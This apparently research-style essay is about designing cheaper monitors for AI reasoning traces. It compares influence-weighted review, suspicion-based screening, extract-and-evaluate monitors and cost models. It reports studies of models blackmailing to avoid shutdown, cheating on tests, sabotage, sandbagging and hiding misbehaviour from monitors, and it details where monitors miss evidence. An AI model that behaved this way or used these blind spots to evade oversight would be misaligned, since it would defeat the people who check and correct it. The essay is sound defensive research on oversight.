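A sequential probability ratio test reads a trace one sentence at a time and updates Λ, the probability of the text so far if the model is misbehaving divided by its probability if the model is not. The test flags the trace if Λ rises above one threshold, clears it if Λ falls below another, and otherwise reads the next sentence. For a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 1%, the thresholds are about 990 and 0.01. If the probabilities are right, the actual error rates will be close to these targets. If the observations are also independent, no other test with the same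 error rates needs fewer observations on average. But sentences in a trace are not independent, and nobody has reliable probabilities for what a misbehaving frontier model writes.

The test saves nothing on the 100-step trace with one incriminating sentence. When the monitor has read all 20 pivotal steps and found nothing, Λ is 0.2, because a misbehaving trace would look that clean one time in five. Each clean ordinary step lowers Λ by another 0.0025, so it reaches 0.01 after 96 steps in total, the same number the fixed plan needs for a 99% detection rate. When each step either proves misbehavior or shows no sign of it, a clean step is only weak evidence of innocence, so the monitor has to keep reading.

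Sequential reading helps when misbehaving traces also contain hints. Suppose the pivotal steps look at least slightly odd in 95% of misbehaving traces and in 5% of innocent ones. The monitor reads the 20 pivotal steps of every trace and reads the other 80 only if something looked odd. It reads an average of 20 + 0.05 × 80 = 24 steps per trace, and it detects 95% of misbehaving traces if a full reading always identifies misbehavior correctly. The fixed plan needed 80 steps to reach that detection rate, so sequential reading cuts the reading by 70% in this example, but the saving depends entirely on the two invented figures. If 20% of innocent traces looked odd, the average would be 36 steps, which is still low. If only 85% of misbehaving traces looked odd, the detection rate could not exceed 85%, however carefully the monitor read the traces it picked out.

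The developer could check the second figure by reading a random 1% of the cleared traces in full, which would add an average of less than one step of reading per trace. But if a million traces include 100 misbehaving ones and the monitor wrongly clears five of them, the sample has only about a 5% chance of including any of those five.

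## Whether misbehaviour shows in the influential steps

The savings in the 100-step example depend on an invented figure, that 80% of misbehaving traces have their evidence in a pivotal step. Nobody appears to have measured the real figure. Influence scores alone can't provide it, because they measure a step's effect on the outcome, and a step can reveal misbehaviour without affecting the outcome.

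### How much a step tells a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measure the evidence in a trace with mutual information. Write *X* for the prompt, *Z* for the trace, *O* for the output that follows, and *Y* for the property the monitor is looking for, such as whether the output cheats. The mutual information between *Y* and *Z*, given the prompt, is

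*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) = *H*(*Y* | *X*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, it is zero when the answer is certain and about 0.69 when both answers are equally likely. Mutual information is therefore how much, on average, reading the trace reduces the uncertainty of someone who already knows the prompt.

This quantity limits how useful a trace can be. Let *δ* be the gain in accuracy when the best possible monitor reads the trace as well as the prompt. Anwar and colleagues prove that

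0 ≤ *δ* ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

Reading traces can raise accuracy by at most 20 percentage points if the mutual information is 0.02, and by at most 2 points if it is 0.0002.

They also split up everything that a trace reveals about the output:

*I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*) = *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) + *I*(*O*; *Z* | *Y*, *X*).

The last term is information about features of the output other than *Y*. Suppose an agent's trace determines which sorting algorithm a program will use but contains no clue about whether the program cheats. All the information is then in the last term, so the trace is useless to a monitor looking for cheating even though it strongly affects the output.

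Anwar and colleagues treat the trace as a whole, but the chain rule of information theory also divides it into its steps *S*₁ to *Sₙ*:

*I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) = Σ *I*(*Y*; *Sᵢ* | *X*, *S*₁, …, *Sᵢ*₋₁).

Each term is the evidential value of step *i*, averaged over traces, for a monitor that has read all the earlier steps. In a single trace, a step's evidential value is the KL divergence between the monitor's probability of misbehaviour after reading the step and its probability before. If the remark about deleting the failing tests raises that probability from 2% to 90%, its evidential value is about 3.2, while a step that leaves the probability at 2% has a value of zero.

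The formula gives a reason to expect pivotal steps to contain evidence of misbehaviour, provided the developer measures influence on misbehaviour itself. An ideal monitor would know the model well enough to calculate the exact chance of misbehaviour from any opening part of a trace. At each step, the change in that probability is the step's advantage, with misbehaviour as the chosen outcome. If the monitor reads in order, a step therefore gives it evidence to the extent that the step influences misbehaviour.

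Real monitors fall far short of this ideal. Du and colleagues asked language models to judge, from the text alone, which steps had changed how likely a model was to reach its final answer. About 2% of steps had changed that likelihood by more than ten percentage points. Even after training on the task, the judges did well only on traces that ended in a wrong answer, where 55% to 60% of the steps they ranked in the top 0.5% were influential. For traces that ended in a right answer, the figure was 8% to 16%. These were mathematics problems, but monitors may have similar trouble spotting the step where a model decides to cheat.

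Such a monitor needs sentences that the ideal one doesn't, such as "Therefore, the answer is no" in the job-application experiment by Macar and colleagues. The model rejected about 54% of applicants on average, so a monitor with only this information would raise its estimated probability of rejection from 54% to 99% after reading the sentence, while an ideal monitor's estimate would barely change.

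The difference is larger when a monitor skips steps. How much evidence it gets from step *i* depends on which other steps it has already read. If a model states its plan three times, the repetitions add no evidence for a monitor that read the first statement, but they add a lot for one that skipped it. Redundancy therefore lowers the influence of each statement while giving a selective monitor more chances to find the evidence.

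The formula also assumes that *Y* depends only on the prompt and the output. But developers often want to know a model's motive, as with sandbagging, and the only evidence of it may be a sentence that states it, whether or not that sentence affected the answer.

### Statements of survival in blackmail traces

Macar and colleagues' blackmail experiments include sentences of this kind. A model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. At 4:53 pm it reads that the company will wipe it at 5 pm, that a manager called Kyle is the only person who can stop this, and that Kyle is having an affair. The model also has a scratchpad that, according to the prompt, nobody else will see.

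The researchers tested four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen models. They collected 20 traces that led to blackmail from each model and sampled 100 rollouts for every sentence. GPT-4.1-mini classified how each rollout ended, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also sorted the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing a wish to survive.

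Statements such as "My primary goal is survival" had almost no effect on the decision. Their counterfactual++ importance, which counts only rollouts where the idea never comes back, was about 0.001 to 0.003. If blackmail and restraint were equally likely, this would be a shift of two to four percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance for any one sentence. These statements were also the easiest kind to remove by resampling, taking one to four rounds. Adding such statements to traces hardly changed the blackmail rate.

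Planning sentences scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision came from spotting the leverage and forming a plan, and that the talk of survival was mostly rationalisation. They call this a null finding and don't claim it settles whether self-preservation plays a role, since their method doesn't examine the model's internals.

The threat to expose Kyle and the statements about survival are both useful to a monitor. If the monitor always reviewed pivotal steps and reviewed the others with probability 0.1, it would read the threat but skip about nine in ten statements about survival. Skipping them would do little harm in these traces, because the plan and the blackmail email also reveal the misbehaviour. It would do serious harm in a trace where the model writes that it must survive at all costs and then does something whose purpose is unclear.

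Every trace in the sample led to blackmail, so it remains unknown how strongly a survival statement indicates blackmail. If 60% of blackmailing traces and 5% of innocent ones contained such a statement, finding one would multiply the odds of blackmail by 12. Finding one would not change the odds if models wrote about survival just as often before sending a polite appeal, though the developer would probably still want to know about it.

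### Influence that no step reveals

Other cases may have no pivotal step. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint, supposedly from a professor, that favoured a wrong answer. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without it. The researchers kept 40 questions on which the model chose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often with the hint. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that gave the hinted answer and never mentioned the hint.

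Macar and colleagues then cut each trace after every sentence, put the text before the cut into a prompt without the hint, and sampled 100 rollouts from each cut. Any remaining bias towards the hinted answer had to come from that text. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the text got longer, with no single sentence responsible for the change. They call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly affects which fact the model recalls, how it frames the evidence and whether it reconsiders, and these small effects add up.

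Thirty sentences that each raise the probability by two percentage points can take a model from 20% to 80% without any of them qualifying as pivotal. Reading them all might not help much, because each looks like ordinary reasoning. One difference was that hinted traces contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. When evidence is this diffuse, a monitor loses it in proportion to the text it skips. Suppose an unhinted trace contains ten on average and a hinted one seven, and that they occur independently. Counting them in a full hinted trace would typically multiply the odds that a hint was at work by about 1.65, while counting them in a fifth of the text would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

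A model can also settle on its answer before it starts writing. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 moral dilemmas from Scruples, with and without a cue suggesting that the person describing the dilemma was not in the wrong. Without the cue, 58% of traces contained at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the final answer. With the cue, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of traces contained such a step. Pivotal steps were therefore less common in the traces that most needed checking.

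This may not hold for other models. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on GPT-OSS-20B and found influential passages in 15% of traces without a cue and 24% with one. The margins of error overlap, so the result suggests only that a cue doesn't always remove the pivotal steps.

Bürger and colleagues show that diffuse influence can persist on problems where the model needs its chain of thought. In their diagnosis experiment, the model might have used an attribute such as the patient's sex in a single pass at the end. To test this, they took traces the model had written without the attribute and found the point where its preferred answer stopped changing. They then added the attribute to the prompt, kept the trace and the model's internal state fixed, and recalculated only the answer.

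If the model had been adding the attribute at the end, this should have reproduced nearly the whole effect, but it reproduced about 7% for the patient's sex and 14% for the other attribute tested. Most of the influence therefore passed through the written reasoning, either by slightly biasing many steps or in a few scattered passes. Yet the judge that read the traces almost never found the model using either attribute. It did not count a bare mention as use, since models often copy out all the patient's details at the start and then ignore some.

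Bürger and colleagues use these results to replace the simple distinction between traces a model needs and traces it doesn't with four levels. At level 0, the model may not need the trace. At level 1, it needs the trace to reach its answer, and at level 2 it also needs the trace to process the property the monitor is meant to detect. Level 3 requires a run of consecutive passes devoted mainly to that property. They found monitoring failures at levels 0 to 2 and expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the run is long enough.

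Even a monitor that reads every step and has been told what to look for can miss an unstated influence. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Stickland, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on everyday choices such as which flight to book. Sometimes the user mentioned in passing that one airline had been criticised for its labour practices. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on this fact and hide that it had done so. When the model changed its choice, a GPT-5-based monitor detected the influence in 62% of cases with the instruction and 16% with the passing remark.

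So models that were trying to hide something were detected more often than models that had merely absorbed a bias, which is encouraging for catching deliberate deception. But a reasonable-sounding instruction to focus on practical factors such as price and timing cut detection of the passing remark from 16% to 5%, even though the remark still swayed the models nearly as often. The results vary by task, and on open-ended coding the monitor detected 93% of the influences from passing remarks.

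### Plans that the model has to write down

The case for the proposal is stronger when misbehaviour requires explicit reasoning. Duzan and Stickland rewrote some of the remarks as chains of facts. The prompt might say that one company operates the airline, that another handles its baggage, and that a regulator fined the second company for withholding overtime pay. The model had to find these facts in different parts of the prompt and connect them before they could affect its choice. Detection rose from 12% to 51%. For Claude Opus 4.5 it rose from 6% to 76%, although that model needed a chain of 15 links, while most of the others needed six.

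Sentences in which a model plans its actions are often both influential and incriminating. OpenAI gives the example of a bug hidden in 10,000 lines of new code, which a reviewer could easily miss unless the agent writes something like "Let's hack" in its reasoning. If such a sentence commits the agent to cheating, ranking sentences by their influence on cheating would put it near the top.

The rest of the trace doesn't have to be an honest record either. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) considers how a developer might build a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would first show that the model can't do something dangerous, such as copying itself out of the company's computers, without its chain of thought. They would then show that a monitor catches the model if it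 uses its chain of thought to work out how. Irrelevant or invented reasoning elsewhere in the trace doesn't weaken this argument, and neither does hidden reasoning about harmless matters.

This argument supports selective review in general, not influence weighting in particular. Suppose a dangerous plan takes 20 recognisable sentences and the monitor inspects each sentence with probability 0.1. The monitor will read at least one of them 88% of the time, even if none is pivotal. If the plan takes only three sentences, the figure drops to 27%. Influence weighting is therefore most useful for catching short plans, where the argument that the model must write down its reasoning is weakest.

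Bürger and colleagues' results also show a gap in the safety case. Showing that a model can't complete a task without its chain of thought establishes only level 1. That may be enough for self-copying, where the dangerous reasoning is most of the task, but it isn't enough for sandbagging, because a model might need to write out a long solution yet need very little reasoning to decide to spoil it.

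The gap may grow as models improve. OpenAI reports that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can give models more control over what they write. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in the institute's pre-deployment tests.

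### Training models to write more evidence

A developer can try to put more evidence into the trace. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes extra training that rewards a model when its trace is informative about its output. For each prompt the model writes *n* traces with outputs, and output *oᵢ*, which followed trace *zᵢ*, earns

reward = (1/|*oᵢ*|) × [ log *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) − log( (1/*n*) Σ *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*) ) ],

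where |*oᵢ*| is the length of the output. The reward is high if the output is much more probable after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt. If those probabilities are 60% and 20%, the part in square brackets is ln 3, or about 1.1. A trace that would fit any output earns nothing.

The method caps the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. It also penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from inventing a private code. The training needs no examples of misbehaviour and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular monitor.

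One test started with a small Qwen model that had learned to hide its cheating on coding tasks from a monitor. The extra training reduced cheating from 86% to 27% of solutions. The monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4% of cheats before the training, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Without the penalty, the detection rate reached 55%, but the false alarm rate was 20%.

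On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the training also made it easier to predict from part of a DeepSeek model's trace whether its response would be safe. On HarmBench, one of the three, accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe responses rose from 64% to 75% for a monitor and from 71% to 80% for an activation probe.

The gains don't guarantee more evidence of any particular misbehaviour, because the model is rewarded for information about its output in general. It could earn the reward by explaining its choice of sorting algorithm in more detail. The researchers had deliberately induced most of the faults in the models they tested, and the effect on stronger agents is unknown.

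The training also makes traces longer. On Scruples, GPT-OSS-20B's traces grew from about 33 sentences to 61 without a cue and from 35 to 78 with one. The share of traces containing an influential passage rose only slightly, from 15% to 18% without a cue and from 24% to 32% with one, and the margins of error overlap. Influential passages therefore became sparser within the text. A monitor that reads everything would have about twice as much to read, so a developer who trained models this way would have more reason to want selective review. These measurements don't show whether the additional evidence falls in the influential passages.

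### Four combinations of influence and evidence

A developer could replace the 80% assumption with a measurement. They would need a few hundred traces with known misbehaviour, and some without any for comparison. They would use rollouts to measure how much each step influences the misbehaviour, and measure the step's evidential value by how much reading it changes a monitor's probability of misbehaviour. They could then calculate what share of the evidence lies in the most influential fifth of the steps. Macar and colleagues have already done part of this work by labelling whether each sentence in the blackmail traces plans or carries out something harmful.

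Until someone makes that measurement, the effect of influence-weighted review is clear only for each kind of step:

| | High evidential value | Low evidential value |
|---|---|---|
| High influence | A plan to expose Kyle's affair unless he cancels the wipe. The monitor almost always reads it and catches the case. | The idea of converting 66666₁₆ to decimal. The monitor almost always reads it and learns nothing about misbehaviour. |
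| Low influence | "My primary goal is survival". The monitor usually skips it and may miss a plain warning. | A repeated calculation, or one small nudge from an unmentioned hint. The monitor usually skips it and saves the cost. Reading the nudge would rarely have exposed the hint. |

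## Selecting steps by suspicion instead of influence

A developer who wants evidence of misbehaviour could look for suspicious steps, regardless of their influence. A cheap monitor, such as a small language model, would read the whole trace and pass anything suspicious to a stronger, more expensive one. In the blackmail traces, it would probably flag "My primary goal is survival", a sentence that a monitor focused on pivotal steps would usually skip.

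Selecting steps by suspicion requires something to read every word, unlike influence-weighted review, so it saves money only if the first reading costs much less than the second.

### Extract-and-evaluate monitoring

Extract-and-evaluate monitoring divides the work between two models. The extractor receives the agent's chain of thought and actions, assesses whether anything in them is suspicious, and copies out the passages that support its assessment. The evaluator receives only those passages and a description of the agent's task, and outputs a suspicion score. The developer flags every trace that scores above a threshold.

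The researchers behind the method had noticed that ordinary monitors often quoted an incriminating passage but still gave the trace a low score. They tested the method on BigCodeBench-Sabotage, where a model writes a short Python program and carries out a hidden side task, such as making the program at least twice as long as a reference solution. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, did both the extracting and the evaluating.

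The researchers set the false alarm rate at 1% and compared extract-and-evaluate's detection rate with those of four baselines. One monitor read only the actions, one read only the chain of thought, and one read both. The fourth took a weighted average of the scores from the first and third. The researchers used the best baseline in each subgroup of the results, which made the comparison demanding, but extract-and-evaluate still detected 16.8 percentage points more of the sabotage. An early version of the work reported a gain of 23.7 points because of a bug, and the corrected figure for that version was 12.0. The corrected gain came entirely from subtle side tasks, which the action-only monitor caught less than half the time.

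The 16.8-point gain is in accuracy, and the method probably cost more than a single reading. In the earlier illustration, writing a token costs five times as much as reading one, and the trace is 10,000 tokens long. If the monitor writes 1,000 tokens, reading the whole trace and writing its output costs as much as reading 15,000 tokens. Adding an evaluator of the same size that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 1,000 raises the total to 21,000, or 40% more.

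Savings appear when the evaluator is a larger model that would otherwise have read the whole trace. In the same units, suppose the larger model charges five times as much per token:

| Trace length in tokens | Large model reads everything | Small extractor | Large evaluator | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 40% |
| 100,000 | 525,000 | 105,000 | 30,000 | 74% |

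The saving can't exceed 80%, because the extractor still reads the whole trace at a fifth of the price. In the experiments, using the larger GPT-4.1 as the evaluator while keeping GPT-4.1-mini as the extractor raised the gain from 16.8 to 31.5 points.

Surprisingly, the monitor did better with less text. The sabotaging models often described the side task openly in their reasoning, and the monitor treated this openness as evidence that the user had requested the task, even though its input included the user's instructions. An evaluator given a short task description and a few excerpts detects the mismatch more easily. Across three test environments, extract-and-evaluate performed best in seven of eight combinations of monitor and environment. The advantage was smaller for a stronger monitor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may shrink as monitors improve. However, the transcripts were only 1,000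 to 40,000 tokens long, and longer ones might confuse even strong monitors.

The evaluator can't recover anything that the extractor leaves out. In SHADE-Arena, a set of longer tasks for personal assistants, the extractor fairly often decided that the side task was harmless and omitted the most suspicious passages. The extractor also tended to miss mentions of the side task that called for a needlessly long program. An instruction to write more code doesn't sound dangerous, so a search for suspicious language can easily miss it.

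Later tests by other groups are less favourable. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) used about 6,200 synthetic agent transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and in others a malicious instruction arrives through a tool. On the split requests, extract-and-evaluate had an AUC of 0.953, against 0.952 for a monitor that read the full context. AUC is the probability that a monitor gives a random harmful transcript a higher score than a random innocent one. Extract-and-evaluate more often raised its first alarm at the right time, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm (50% of cases against 43%), but it needed two model calls per message instead of one.

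Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) found in *Back to Basics* that, on a harder set of sabotage cases, the method missed the harmful action entirely in about half of its failures.

### Where to spend the second look

If the budget allows a second look at only some traces, the developer can choose them using a rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, proved in 1933. The rule uses a likelihood ratio like Λ in the sequential test. This ratio is the probability of the first reader's report, such as a suspicion score, if the model is misbehaving, divided by the probability of the same report if it is not.

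According to the lemma, if a rule may send only a fixed share of innocent traces for checking, it catches the most misbehaving ones by starting with the highest ratio and working down. For example, if two groups each contain 1% of all innocent traces and have ratios of 50 and 2, the first contains 50% of the misbehaving traces and the second only 2%. Checking either group uses up the same allowance of innocent traces, so the rule should choose the first group first.

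The lemma limits second looks at innocent traces, while the developer's budget limits second looks at all traces. The difference hardly matters when misbehaviour is rare, because nearly every trace that gets a second look is innocent.

Here is an example with invented figures:

| First reader's verdict | Share of misbehaving traces | Share of innocent traces | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
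| Very suspicious | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Slightly suspicious | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Nothing suspicious | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

A second look at 1% of traces could catch 60% of the misbehaviour, and a second look at 10% could catch 90%. As with selection by influence, catching the rest would add the most cost, because the expensive monitor would have to read everything.

The likelihood ratio also corrects for wording that sounds bad but is common. If the word "exploit" appears in half of misbehaving traces and a quarter of innocent ones, because many users work in computer security, its ratio is only 2. A remark that nobody checks the logs might appear in 5% of misbehaving traces and 0.1% of innocent ones, for a ratio of 50. The remark should get priority for a second look, even though it appears in far fewer misbehaving traces. In *Combining Cost Constrained Runtime Monitors for AI Safety* (2025),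 Hua and colleagues report that a procedure based on likelihood ratios had more than twice the detection rate of a naive baseline in a code review setting.

The budget also has to cover the first reader. If the first reader costs *c*₁ per trace, the second costs *c*₂, and a share *e* of traces goes on to the second, the average cost is *c*₁ + *ec*₂. This is less than the cost of sending everything to the second reader only if

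1 − *e* > *c*₁ / *c*₂,

so the first reader has to settle a larger share of traces than the ratio of the two costs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this rule for choosing between cheap and expensive models, and warns that it can fail with more than two stages. In one example the stages cost 1, 2 and 100. The first settles only 10% of cases, well below the 50% that the rule requires, but still reduces the average cost from 22 to 12.8, because the cases it settles would otherwise have gone to the third stage. A developer with several layers of monitoring, as OpenAI has, would therefore need to compare the cost of the whole system with and without each layer.

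### What the first reading costs in practice

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the use of first stages that need little computation to a 2001 object detection system by Viola and Jones, which quickly rejected most negative examples and saved its computing power for the unclear ones. AI companies now use the same idea to screen conversations.

Some of the most detailed compute figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that screens chats for attempts to get dangerous information out of Claude. In one version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per chat as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The first classifier accounted for 77% of the total compute because it read everything. By these figures, the two stages together used about 43% as much compute as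 running the second classifier on all traffic, a saving of 57%.

The researchers then replaced the first classifier with an activation probe, which costs almost nothing to run. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The new system cost about an eighth as much as the earlier two-stage version and refused only 0.05% of real queries. These savings were measured on production traffic, but the system looks for harmful content in conversations, which may be easier to recognise than a model's bad intentions in a long chain of thought.

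Simple text-matching rules can also screen steps first. *StepShield* (2026) reports that such rules settled 74.2% of agents' steps and reduced the cost of a language-model judge by about three quarters. These figures alone don't show how many of those steps the rules settled correctly.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) describes a very small classifier, with about 14 million parameters, for a first check of complete agent runs. Training took 15 hours on a laptop and used runs from *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a dataset in which agents cheat on command-line tasks, for example by finding out how the checker works and satisfying it without doing the task. The classifier turns each run into a list of 128 numbers, with similar lists for runs that have the same labels. A simple statistical model then estimates the probability of cheating from the list.

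On tasks it had not seen, the classifier caught 83% of cheating runs at a false alarm rate of 5%. On a subset of 442 runs, it caught 91%, while a judge based on OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 caught 71%. Belenky and colleagues estimate that the judge costs about one cent per run and the classifier about a millionth of a dollar, which makes the classifier between 1,000 and 100,000 times cheaper. They didn't measure these costs, and they compare the judge's list price with only the cost of the classifier's electricity, so the true ratio is probably smaller. Even if the classifier were only 100 times cheaper than the judge, the cost of the first reading would be negligible.

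If a developer sent only the runs the classifier flagged at this setting to an expensive monitor, the monitor would read about 5% of innocent runs. The detection rate would be at most 83%, and lower if the monitor missed misbehaviour in the runs it read. In the earlier 100-step example, reading only the pivotal steps caught 80% of cases and cut the reading by 80%. The classifier's figure comes from an experiment, while the example used invented rates, so on current evidence selecting by suspicion is the better way to save money on monitoring for this kind of misbehaviour.

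The classifier depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning. Without that text, it caught only 9% of cheating runs, and a version trained without the text caught 23%. *Terminal Wrench* reports that the larger judge's detection rate also fell, from 82% to 44%, when the researchers removed the agents' commentary.

Belenky and colleagues also deleted actions one at a time to see which ones the classifier relied on. About 54% of the total effect came from the first fifth of each cheating run, where agents typically inspected the checker. Deleting the single most important action from each run reduced the classifier's detection rate from 91% to 64% and the GPT-5.4 judge's from 71% to 60%. This is some of the best available evidence that signs of misbehaviour are concentrated in a few places. But the judge still caught about 60% with five actions deleted, so much of the evidence was elsewhere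 or repeated. Deleting a random action also lowered the judge's AUC almost as much as deleting the most important one (to 0.943 against 0.939).

Such a small classifier may not work on other kinds of misbehaviour. The training runs came from only three agent models, and the cheating agents had all been told to cheat. Small changes in wording can also cause the classifier to make mistakes. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* finds a similar limit on five other monitoring tasks, where methods trained on data from the task did well but ready-made methods and ordinary language-model monitors generalised poorly. A developer therefore needs examples of a kind of misbehaviour before training a small classifier to detect it, much as measuring a step's influence on misbehaviour requires specifying the misbehaviour in advance.

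### False alarms from isolated passages

Models that behave well also write about cheating, hints and rules, often because they are deciding against misconduct. A monitor that reacts to particular phrases will flag their reasoning too.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to a wrong answer, such as metadata that named the answer. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite then read the traces and looked for misbehaviour. The researchers define the monitor's over-sensitivity as

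over-sensitivity = (share of all traces flagged) × (share of answers kept despite the cue).

Over-sensitivity averaged 54.7% for traces from Qwen3-14B. The measure is meant to show how often the monitor flags a model that resisted the cue, but it isn't a false alarm rate, because it multiplies the overall shares of flagged traces and resisted cues as if they were independent. Suppose a monitor flags 70% of traces and the model resists the cue in 80%. Over-sensitivity is then 56%, but the share of traces in which the monitor flags a model that resisted could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The false alarm rate, counted only among traces where the model resisted, would be between 62.5% and 87.5%. Anywhere in that range, the monitor's flags would need a second check to be useful.

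In one example, a model wrote that its own analysis pointed to B, that the metadata indicated C, and that the metadata might be wrong. It kept B, but the monitor wrongly flagged it as relying on the metadata.

Excerpts could easily make the problem worse, though this study didn't test that because its monitors read whole traces. If an extractor copied only the sentence about the metadata indicating C, the evaluator wouldn't see that the model later rejected it.

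Refusals cause similar mistakes. Pramod and colleagues wrote transcripts in which the agent refuses a harmful request at the point where it would otherwise have begun to carry it out. With most models, monitors told to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, although their thresholds allowed false alarms on at most 10% of ordinary innocent ones. In a study by Belenky and colleagues, the GPT-5.4 judge's median suspicion score was 0.94 for runs where the agent had refused an instruction to cheat, and 0.05 for ordinary honest runs.

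Sometimes even the full trace is not enough to detect cheating. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a small test in which a model had to detect cheating from an agent's run without records of what happened on the computer. The model missed 65% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs.

A second look can remove many false alarms if the second reader gets enough context. In *SilentCall* (2026), a fast classifier caught every malicious tool call but also flagged 16.35% of innocent ones. Adding a language-model judge reduced this to 1.73% and raised the average delay from 4 milliseconds to 520. The malicious calls were all identical, so the test is better evidence about false alarms than about detection. Researchers measured the gain on BigCodeBench-Sabotage at a fixed false alarm rate of 1%, so excerpts don't have to cause more false alarms. A developer should still let the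 evaluator ask for the surrounding text before it sends a passage to a person.

### Influence, suspicion or both

The two approaches fail on different steps, so a developer might combine them by reviewing a step if it is either influential or suspicious:

| | Influence | Suspicion | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must be read first | Nothing extra if a probe scores steps as the model writes them. Measuring influence directly takes many rollouts. | The whole trace, by a cheap reader. | The whole trace, by a cheap reader. The developer also needs influence scores. |
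| Access to internals | A probe needs activations, from the monitored model or from a small open model that reads the trace. | None for a reader of text. A suspicion probe needs activations. | The same as for influence. |
| What is missed | Evidence in steps with little influence, such as a passing remark about motive. | Evidence in ordinary-looking steps, such as a plan to write needlessly long code. | Evidence in steps that have little influence and look ordinary, such as one small nudge from a hint. |
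| False alarms | Fewer from alarming wording, because wording doesn't determine the selection. Missing context can still cause them. | More likely, because the selection favours passages that sound bad. | Both kinds. |

Reviewing both influential and suspicious steps costs more than reviewing only one kind. On a fixed budget, reviewing an influential step that looks harmless means leaving a suspicious one unreviewed. A developer with labelled traces could choose between them by calculating the likelihood ratio for each combination of influence and suspicion. If influential steps held no more evidence than other steps with the same suspicion score, the developer could ignore influence.

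Influence could also help after the selection. AttriCoT or a similar method could trace a suspicious sentence back to earlier steps, which the evaluator could read as context. This would address the false alarms directly, and the developer would need to compute influence scores only for the few traces that contain something suspicious.

### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison between influence-weighted monitoring and full reading. A comparison would need traces with known misbehaviour and innocent traces from the same tasks. One possible source is HackBench, introduced in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which contains real agent runs with natural and artificial cheating, and audited labels that identify the cheating commands. Experimenters would still have to label the reasoning sentences. They would also need an open model they could rerun in the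 same environments, because influence depends on the model that wrote the trace. The set should include cheating that requires a long plan, cases where only a stated motive reveals the misbehaviour, and answers swayed by an unmentioned hint, because the proposal may work for only some of these.

The same monitor would then review the same traces under four selection rules:

- random steps
- the steps with the most influence on the misbehaviour
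- the steps that a cheap reader finds most suspicious
- the steps that rank highest on influence and suspicion combined

Each rule would get the same share of the budget for full reading, for instance 10%, 20% or 50%, and the same amount of context around each step. Full reading would be the benchmark. The experimenters would set each rule's threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate, then compare detection rates. They should choose the thresholds on innocent traces kept separate from the test data, because Pramod and colleagues found that choosing thresholds on the test data inflated their timing scores by about 0.12 on average.

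With 200 misbehaving traces and a detection rate near 80%, the margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points. With 500 innocent traces, a 5% false alarm rate would mean about 25 false alarms. If the traces resembled those in *Thought Anchors*, 100 rollouts per step would take about 21 billion tokens for all 700 traces, or $21,000 at a dollar per million tokens. Agents' traces are often much longer, and the cost grows with both the number of steps and their length, so the experimenters might have to use fewer rollouts or choose short tasks.

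The experimenters should compare the rules under two ways of counting compute. The first would count only the monitor's own reading towards the budget, not the compute used to produce the influence scores from rollouts or the suspicion scores. This would show whether pivotal steps contain the evidence at all. The second would replace the rollouts with a probe's predictions and count all the compute each rule uses, including the low-compute reader's pass over the whole trace.

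If influence did no better than random selection in the first comparison, the probe would not be worth building. If it beat random selection in the first but did not beat suspicion in the second, a developer would do better to spend the money on a cheap reader. Influence would be worth adding only if the combined rule caught more misbehaviour than suspicion alone at the same total cost.

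## Human reviewers who are shown marked steps

The experiment just described would compare automated monitors, but people judge the most serious cases, as they do at OpenAI. Reviewers' time is the scarcest monitoring resource, so pivotal steps might be worth finding just to show reviewers where to look. Software could highlight those steps in the full trace or show only those steps.

### How long a trace takes to read

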